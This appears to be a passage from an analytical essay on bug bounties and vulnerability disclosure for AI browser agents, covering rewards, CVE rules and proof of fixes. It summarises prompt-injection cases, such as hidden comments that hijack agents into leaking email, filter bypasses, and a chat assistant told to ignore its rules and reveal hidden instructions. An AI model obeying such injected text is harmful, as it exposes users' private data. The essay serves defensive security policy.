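| High-impact sandbox escape that doesn't involve a memory error | up to $20,000 |
| Medium-severity flaw that doesn't involve a memory error, if the report includes or leads to a fix | $2,000 |

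*Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) correctly describes the reversal as partial. Under the March 2025 rules, a controlled write could earn up to $70,000 in the network or GPU process and $90,000 in a process outside the sandbox. The same kind of demonstration now earns at most $20,000, unless it forms part of a larger attack.

Google applied the new amounts to reports sent after 30 April that it had not yet evaluated. The researcher who had already received $2,500 for the August bug presumably gets nothing more. Google also brought back a $2,000 bonus for contributing a new fuzzer. The company says the programme is meant to improve its internal testing by identifying which flaws are severe and hard to find. Paying for a fuzzer fits that aim better than paying for individual bugs, because a fuzzer keeps finding them.

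### $250,000 for six days' work

A full exploit chain combines several flaws so that opening a web page lets an attacker run programs on the victim's computer. Google kept its top reward for these in April. The startup XBOW earned $250,000 for a chain it developed between 2 and 7 August. IlSoftware.it's *Chrome violato in 6 giorni con l'AI* (2026) reports that XBOW spent about $40,000 on AI models, mainly for agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. XBOW estimates that the same work would once have taken four specialists six to nine months.

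The reward was more than six times the model bill, which excludes the researchers' time. People chose the targets, checked the agents' conclusions and decided which flaws to combine. Playtech's *Un AI a ajutat cercetătorii să „spargă” Chrome în șase zile* quotes XBOW's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt as saying the team used a good deal of human expertise and judgment. Someone without that expertise might not get the same result with $40,000.

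Cubbins (2026) calls Google's $250,000 bounty for an AI-assisted Chrome exploit a record, but Google's highest award in 2025 was also $250,000. According to OKDIARIO, the April rules limited full-chain bonuses to four, and Google had awarded all of them by 16 October. Google hasn't announced when it will offer more.

XBOW's speed was unusual even among researchers who use AI. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes another team's three months of part-time work on a chain of five Chrome flaws. The team did most of the work with Gemini, Claude and Codex, and earned $117,000 from the Chrome programme.

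### Google will publish its better reports

Google will automatically publish reports that are submitted to the Google & Alphabet VRP on or after 1 December and earn at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and 7 days after telling the researcher about the reward. Researchers can stay anonymous and suggest edits, such as removing login cookies. Google exempts special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. It expects to publish the first reports in early 2027.

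Chrome's programme already publishes its reports, so the policy changes little for a flaw in the browser's agent. Google doesn't say in the announcement whether it will apply the policy to the AI VRP. If it does, a report of serious data theft from Gmail could qualify, but judging by the average award at the Tokyo event, many AI reports would earn too little.

Google hopes researchers and their AI agents will learn from the published reports. The reports could also make convincing imitations easier to produce, so publishing them may not reduce the number of duplicate submissions.

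### Did the price of agent flaws change?

The last announced reward for Chrome's agent was "up to $20,000", in December 2025. There is no evidence that Google has since cut it, but no confirmation that it stayed the same. Neither SecurityWeek's report on the April changes nor Help Net Security's on the October ones mentions an agent category.

If that amount still applies, a researcher can earn as much for a serious breach of the agent's boundaries as for a controlled memory write from a web page, which paid several times more under the March 2025 rules. This would make agent flaws more attractive than before, relative to memory-safety bugs. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* says Google's April changes also favour flaws that automated tools struggle to detect. A bypass of the agent's origin limits may well be one, because the researcher has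 to understand what the agent should be allowed to do for a particular task.

The October categories might also cover some agent flaws, judging by how Help Net Security describes them. For example, a researcher might find a kind of web address that Chrome's address check fails to block. That isn't a memory error, and the researcher could suggest a specific correction, so the $2,000 reward for medium-severity flaws might apply if the agent category doesn't. A hidden comment that misleads the planning model would fit poorly, because nobody can supply a complete correction. The $20,000 reward for sandbox escapes seems even less likely to apply, because an agent can copy a user's mailbox without leaving the sandbox, though the user may lose as much as in a traditional escape.

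OpenAI, by contrast, raised its general security rewards in November. Neither company is known to have changed what it pays for a successful injection.

### Will agent bounties get the same flood?

None of the vendors has published how many agent reports it receives or what share are valid. Bawa attributes the rise in Chrome's security bugs to AI models that are good at finding vulnerabilities. Elsewhere in the summary, she says another team is tuning the agent's defences and building new attack datasets, but she doesn't mention a surge in agent reports. This is weak evidence that there wasn't one, since a quarterly summary could easily leave it out.

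The incentives suggest that a flood is possible. For someone who sends AI-written reports in bulk, sending one more is profitable if

pR > c

where *p* is the chance that the vendor accepts it, *R* is the reward, and *c* is the cost of producing it. At a reward of $500, about what OpenAI's safety bounty paid at first, a 1% chance of acceptance makes a report worth $5. If a model can write one for less, the sender makes money even when 99 out of 100 fail. At Google's old rate of 5 to 30 minutes each, the vendor would spend 8 to 50 hours on those hundred reports to find the one worth paying for. The 1% is only an illustration, but the same calculation shows a risk in Google's October increase. Quadrupling the base reward also quadruples what a careless report is worth, unless the demand for proof lowers its chances enough.

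Injection attempts are especially easy to produce because they consist of text. Chen and colleagues' automated attacker made injections far more successful by revising them repeatedly. A similar method could produce many working attacks, so agent bounties might receive large numbers of valid reports as well as invented ones.

Valid injections could be harder to triage than memory-safety bugs. A memory error usually leaves a trace showing where in the code it happened, which helps a triager recognise duplicate reports. Two differently worded hidden comments leave no such trace, even if they exploit the same weakness in the model. The triager may also have to run each one many times. If the vendor rejects a report because its internal attacker had already found something similar, the researcher cannot check that claim.

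The tools behind the flood of traditional reports may not be as good at finding other agent flaws. In ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached the highest level on 21 of 41 flaws with occasional human hints, and GPT-5.5 did so on 2. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, which helped develop the test, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) that the results may not carry over even to web applications. An agent that moves between several websites differs from a JavaScript engine at least as much as a web application does.

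Existing rules for agent bounties make bulk reporting harder. OpenAI requires an attack to work at least half the time, and Google asks for a recording and a demonstration of harm. A sender would have to set up test accounts and run the whole attack, which is more work than writing a plausible description. AI agents can do much of that work too, so the rules may not hold back bulk reports for long. Vendors could then automatically replay each submitted page against their own agent, and have a person read only the reports where private data leaves the test account.

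## How agent bounties differ from traditional vulnerability disclosure

A vendor that replays submitted attacks automatically still has to decide what a successful run proves and whether it shows the same flaw as an earlier report. Traditional disclosure has fairly settled answers to these questions, but they assume that a triager can reproduce the flaw, a developer can fix it once, and a public database can list the affected versions. Prompt injection makes all three assumptions less reliable.

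### What counts as a flaw

The CVE system defines vulnerabilities more broadly than many agent bounties do. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) apply to the organisations that issue CVEs, often the vendors themselves. Under these rules, a vulnerability can be a weakness that an attacker exploits to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It can also be a set of conditions that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

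Agent hijacking seems to qualify as a vulnerability, because users reasonably expect that a stranger's Reddit comment can't expose their email, even if no vendor has written that down. A numbering authority also is not allowed to decide whether to assign an identifier solely on the fact that the technology is AI. An agent that deletes the wrong files without an attacker fits the definition less well, since nobody has exploited anything.

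Insecure default settings should count too if they let an attacker exploit the product directly. Comet looks like a good example, because its agent could enter a password vault unless the user blocked it. Authorities may make an exception for defaults that are well documented and widely known, and a vendor could cite its published warnings about prompt injection. But few users would understand from a general warning that a calendar invitation can open their password vault.

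The CVE rules are stricter about detectors. Under these rules, bypassing an inherently imperfect detector should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or the vendor made a specific mistake in implementing it. A new wording that Chrome's injection classifier misses would probably not get a CVE. Google's bounty may be more generous, because The Hacker News lists bypassing a mitigation among the results that earn a reward. Zenity's method of reaching local files by adding a prefix to the address would probably count as a vulnerability under the CVE rules, since it exposed a specific mistake in Perplexity's filter.

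In a bounty, the vendor alone decides whether a report is valid, and vendors have judged similar agent flaws very differently. The vendor usually makes the first decision on a CVE too, but it can be overruled. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to issue a CVE or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation that supervises CVE issuers must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that organisation has another issuer assign the CVE. Researchers whose reports OpenAI or Anthropic turned down could try this route, although a CVE brings no money.

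### Proof and severity

Researchers usually prove a traditional flaw with a file that triggers it, but for a prompt injection they also need to show how often the attack works. Among the main vendors, only OpenAI is known to set a minimum success rate, which is 50%.

The usual severity scores have no input for an attack's success rate. Many public records use CVSS, a formula that scores each flaw from 0 to 10. Its inputs include how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs, whether the user has to take part, and how much harm results. An attack that works every time could get the same score as one that works in one run out of fifty, unless the scorer counts the low success rate as complexity.

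CVSS scores can also vary for a single flaw. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw, gives a recent example of prompt injection in its entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The flaw, in an open-source AI tool called DeepSeek-Reasonix, scored 5.3, 6.3 or 7.5, depending on the version of the CVSS formula. A vendor that used these scores to set rewards for hijackings would still have to account separately for how often an attack succeeds.

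### Are two wordings one flaw or two?

Suppose one researcher reports a hidden comment that makes an agent forward the user's email, and another reports a differently worded comment that does the same. Under the CVE rules, these are separate flaws if they are "independently fixable", meaning the vendor can fix either one without fixing the other.

Two differently worded comments that each trick a browser agent into sending email could count as one flaw or two, depending on the fix. If the vendor filters out one wording, the other still works, which suggests two flaws. Requiring the user's approval before the agent sends email stops both attacks, which suggests one. Treating them as one flaw makes more sense, because an attacker can easily reword a comment to avoid the filter. A numbering authority that is unsure should also issue a single CVE.

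A vendor could set rewards by counting the limits that attackers cross instead of the texts they use. If one comment leaks email through a web address and another leaks it through a form, the vendor may need to make two changes and should probably pay for two flaws. The vendor should treat a misled model and a missing confirmation prompt as one flaw if an attack needs both and neither does harm alone.

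This approach is hard on a researcher who finds a much more reliable wording of a known injection, because the vendor might learn a lot from it but pay nothing. In one part of its bounty policy, Anthropic warns that it will probably close reports as duplicates if a broader fix already under way would cover them. That is reasonable if the fix arrives soon, but vendors are always working on a broader fix for prompt injection.

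Traditional programmes have trouble with duplicates too. In July forum notes published by the CVE Program (2026), Ken Williams of Broadcom describes organisations finding a flaw themselves and then receiving an outside report of it months later.

### Why a fix is harder to verify

After fixing a memory-safety bug, a developer can usually run the researcher's file again to see whether it still triggers the bug, and a single run is normally enough. The fix can still be faulty in other ways. Google Project Zero (2019), a security research team at Google, describes several patches that were incomplete or introduced another vulnerability.

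A single clean run says much less about an injection. If the attack still succeeds with probability *q* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* retests all miss it is:

(1 − q)ⁿ

If an attack still works 5% of the time after a fix, there is about a 60% chance that it fails in all 10 retests, and the vendor might then close the report. Doubling the number of retests to 20 lowers that chance only to about 36% (0.95²⁰).

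The vendor can also work out how bad the remaining attack could be. After *n* clean runs, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an attack fails in all 20 test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is still about 14%, so the vendor cannot rule out that it works one time in eight. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 runs with no successful attack.

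Even 300 runs test only one wording of an attack, and similar attacks may still work, as they did on Comet after Brave's final test found no problem. Testing ten rewordings 300 times each would take 3,000 runs for one report, and the result might no longer hold after the next model update. The vendor can keep the attack in a permanent test set and rerun it whenever the model changes, but it can't be as sure the flaw is gone as it could with an ordinary bug.

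A fix is much easier to verify if the browser itself blocks the harmful action, because the tester can send the forbidden command directly without first fooling the model. This gives vendors a good reason to fix reported injection vulnerabilities in the software around the model whenever they can.

### When a prompt injection gets a CVE

Some prompt injections already have CVEs. CIRCL lists one that a researcher reported through the bounty of GitLab, a software development platform. The flaw affected GitLab from version 16.0 onwards, and GitLab fixed it in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw affected versions 2.0 to 2.52.0, and version 2.53.0 fixes it. In both cases, people who run the software can check their version and install the update.

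CVE records for prompt injection are still rare. By mid-November 2026, only 29 CVEs cited the prompt injection entry in Common Weakness Enumeration. VulnCheck, the company that issued the newest of them, had 8,311 CVE records of all kinds in the previous 180 days. The 29 probably exclude many indirect injections because, according to the entry, these may belong under a different type of flaw.

That newest CVE concerns a chat assistant in OpsTree REMS, a monitoring product. A logged-in user could ask the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. Microsoft's Copilot bounty excludes this kind of finding, so a flaw that is assigned a CVE in one product can be ineligible for a reward in another.

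The rules are harder to apply when several browsers use the same model. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code share one CVE. If the weakness comes from using another product, such as a model, the authority has to determine whether that product can be used securely. If it can, each browser that uses the model insecurely gets its own CVE; otherwise, a single CVE covers them all.

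NVIDIA argues that CVEs should generally apply to applications and frameworks, not to AI models, because a model's susceptibility to hostile input is a statistical property that developers must handle in the application. The CVE Board's AI working group, which was drafting guidance on when prompt injections should get CVEs, similarly found that most problems arise in applications (CVE Board, 2025). This view seems right for agentic browsers, since Brave can keep a fallible model away from the user's regular logins. It also gives Microsoft a good reason to accept a report about Copilot in Edge even if the model came from OpenAI.

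The largest gap is that OpenAI generally issues no CVE for flaws on its servers or in model behaviour. The CVE Program recommends a CVE when a flaw could cause significant harm or when people outside the vendor need to act. Users don't have to do anything when OpenAI retrains a model, but the theft of a mailbox probably counts as significant harm. A CVE also doesn't require a version number, because the record can identify an affected product by date.

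Anthropic now also makes these decisions for its own products. Callahan reports in *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that the company became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026.

### When researchers can publish

Google Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, or allows up to 14 more days if a patch is nearly ready. By July 2025, the policy had covered 2,131 flaws that were either fixed or still open, and the team had published 95 of them before users had a patch.

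Project Zero adopted its disclosure deadline after years of letting vendors choose when a vulnerability could be made public. During that time, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. OpenAI's CVE policy is still close to the older practice. Under it, OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent until "a solution or sufficient mitigation is in place". A complete solution to prompt injection may never exist, so the disclosure date depends on what mitigation OpenAI considers sufficient.

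AI companies use disclosure deadlines when they find flaws in other people's software. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes Anthropic's policy as a 90-day window and a 45-day wait after a patch, with possible 14-day extensions and broader exceptions. Garrity found that ten undisclosed flaws had passed the 90 days. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* generally doesn't cover outsiders' reports about Anthropic's own products, which have a separate policy.

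A disclosure deadline would help researchers whose reports stall, but part of Project Zero's argument for one doesn't apply to agents. The team argues that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers little, because a typical report covers only one part of an exploit chain and turning it into an attack takes a lot of skill. It adds that attackers would rather wait for design flaws and logic bugs that need little extra work. A published prompt injection can be that kind of flaw, because anyone can copy the text.

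The same technique may also work on rival products. Zenity's planted browser history affected agents from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a researcher who published as soon as one vendor had a fix could expose the others' users. Roesner and Kohlbrenner avoided this by notifying seven vendors before publishing. Project Zero is usually reluctant to share reports beyond the vendor responsible because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

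One compromise is to describe the mechanism and the harm but withhold the exact text. This makes the attack harder to copy, but it also makes it harder for other researchers to check the fix.

Project Zero has been trying another approach since July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the product and the disclosure deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that this alerts companies that build the affected component into their own products. Early notice could also help browser makers that rely on another company's model, who would then know to ask about a fix.

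If a vendor won't fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details with its own assessment of the vendor's response. It says vendors now triage its reports much more carefully. Under that policy, LayerX could have published its attack on Comet as soon as Perplexity marked it "Not Applicable". Agent bounties could adopt the same rule, since a vendor that sees no security impact has little reason to ask for silence.

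Even after a vulnerability is published, users may not know whether they are still exposed. A vendor can change the model on its servers without changing the browser's version number, and the new model may stop an attack or make an old one work again. A published report about an agent is therefore more useful if it gives the date of each test, the name of the model, and the number of attempts and successes.

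### What the programmes pay for

Researchers who set their own deadline can publish on their own schedule, but they may have to give up a reward. These are the terms the main bounties offer for agent flaws:

| Programme | Scope | Proof required | Top reward | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave | security issues in AI browsing | clear steps to reproduce | double the usual amount, or about $2,000 and beyond on an old price list | flaws Brave already knows about |
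| Google Chrome | injections that breach the agent's boundaries | recording from a fresh session and all files used | $20,000 in December 2025; current amount unconfirmed | prompts the user enters; altered output without further harm |
| Google AI VRP | attacks on AI products, such as data leaks and account changes | unconfirmed | $30,000 with bonuses | jailbreaks; injections that only change the output |
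| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | hijacking and other harmful agent behaviour | for hijacking, success at least 50% of the time | $7,500 | jailbreaks; general product improvements |
| Microsoft Copilot | flaws in Copilot, including in Edge on Windows | complete report; conversation ID requested | $30,000 for code injection, $12,000 for a data leak | injections that affect only the attacker; revealing hidden instructions |
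| Anthropic | flaws in infrastructure and code | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | problems with model content and responses |
| Perplexity | includes Comet; exact scope unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed; one known payment of $6,000 | unconfirmed |

The proof a program requires may matter more to a researcher than its top reward. An attack that works in one run out of five fails OpenAI's test but might still earn a reward from Google.

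### Does a bounty buy from an endless supply?

The main objection to these programmes follows from a warning by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, its technical director David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, which looks similar. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate so that the database never treats it as a command.

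A language model has no equivalent separation because it processes the user's request and the web page as one sequence of text. David C therefore warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and that there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack" to get past a filter.

If he is right, a vendor that pays for a new wording of an attack gets one example out of an endless number. At $500 each, roughly what OpenAI's safety bounty paid at first, a thousand examples would cost $500,000, and attackers could still write more.

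Vendors can use examples of attacks to train their defences, although this gives limited protection against new attacks. OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent on attacks that its automated attacker had found, and a good outside report could serve the same purpose. But Anthropic's safeguards of November 2025 did much worse against later attacks from professionals than on that month's test. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* compares filters for AI models to the firewalls that protect websites, which are at best a safety net against known attacks. It adds that an attacker can hide an injection in a puzzle that a small filtering model can't solve but the main model can.

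Examples also become less useful as they accumulate, since the hundredth rewording of an old technique probably teaches the vendor very little.

Vendors can fix the boundaries around a model even if they can't fix the model itself. Besides fixed safeguards, David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. Comet's agent would have had only a stranger's access after reading a stranger's Reddit comment, so it could not have opened the user's Gmail.

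Applied strictly, that rule would also block useful work, such as reading a shop's email and using its discount code at the checkout. Vendors will want exceptions, and researchers can look for flaws in each one. Such findings, like Zenity's way around Perplexity's rule on local files, hold their value better than new wordings do.

The objection is therefore convincing against paying for the wording of an injection, but much weaker against paying for breaking a limit on the agent. An injection can still show that a limit fails, and the vendor should base the reward on what the attack got past. David C adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Bounties give researchers little reason to make that argument, because they pay for individual flaws, not for advice to remove a feature.

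### Legal protection for researchers

David C also advises vendors to watch for failed actions by an agent, since attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. A researcher's testing can look the same. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that AI companies have often blocked safety research by imposing restrictive terms of service or suspending people who reported flaws.

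Organisations usually protect researchers with a safe harbour, authorising good-faith research and promising not to take legal action over it. Before agentic browsers arrived, Stanford HAI examined seven leading AI developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* explains that most of their promises covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorised account access. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" after seeing an early draft of the safe harbour proposal.

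Agent hijacking falls between these categories because the researcher manipulates a model to show unauthorised access. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that organisations can adopt. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the new safe harbour builds on the company's earlier one and on a US Justice Department policy for good-faith security research. HackerOne's *Safe harbor* notes that a programme's scope still depends on the products it lists, so a researcher may have legal protection for a test but not be eligible for a reward.

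It is unclear how many browser vendors have adopted the AI version of the safe harbour. HackerOne's record of the disclosure programme that Anthropic closed in May 2026 lists the older safe harbour, but its field for the AI one is empty. That record doesn't show which safe harbour terms apply to Anthropic's current bounty.

A vendor's promise not to sue also covers only the vendor. GitHub warns researchers that it cannot bind third parties, and this limit matters more for agents than for most software because agents act on other companies' sites. The attack on Comet went through Reddit and Gmail, and Zenity's attacks on Atlas used WhatsApp and Amazon. OpenAI could promise not to sue over a test like Zenity's, but it could not promise that Amazon wouldn't.

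Researchers can reduce the risk by using their own accounts and imitation websites, as Wang and colleagues did in their benchmark. Vendors may then question whether the attack would work on real sites. They could resolve this by providing test versions of a mailbox, a shop and a forum, and accepting attacks on them as proof. Identical test sites would also make success rates easier to compare.

### Proposals for shared reports

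One technique can affect several browsers, so vendors would benefit from a common record of agent flaws. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* proposes adding standards for AI vulnerabilities to existing systems such as CVE, and supports a US centre where organisations would share information about AI threats. The company has a commercial interest because it sells security products, but using an existing system would spare vendors from checking another database.

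But the CVE system would need to handle the extra work. At the July forum, CVE Program participants said that AI-assisted research had already brought more duplicates, false positives and invented flaws, and that the workload was hard to sustain. If every rewording got its own record, the database would quickly become less useful.

AI incident records are a poor substitute for vulnerability disclosures. OECD's *Prompt Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI's Atlas Browser Exposes Users to Security Risks* covers a flaw that made Atlas treat text resembling a web address as a trusted command from the user. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew the entry from press articles and used AI to label some as "incidents", meaning that harm has occurred, and others as "hazards", meaning only that it could. The entry omits the affected versions and whether OpenAI fixed the flaw, which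 another browser maker or a user would most need to know.

A shared report on an agent flaw could combine the useful parts of a CVE record with details specific to prompt injection. It would list the boundary the attacker crossed, the browsers and models tested, the dates, and the number of attempts and successes. Vendors could receive the exact injection text privately, while the public record described only the technique. New wordings of the injection could go into the existing record, and only an attack that crossed a different boundary would get a new identifier.
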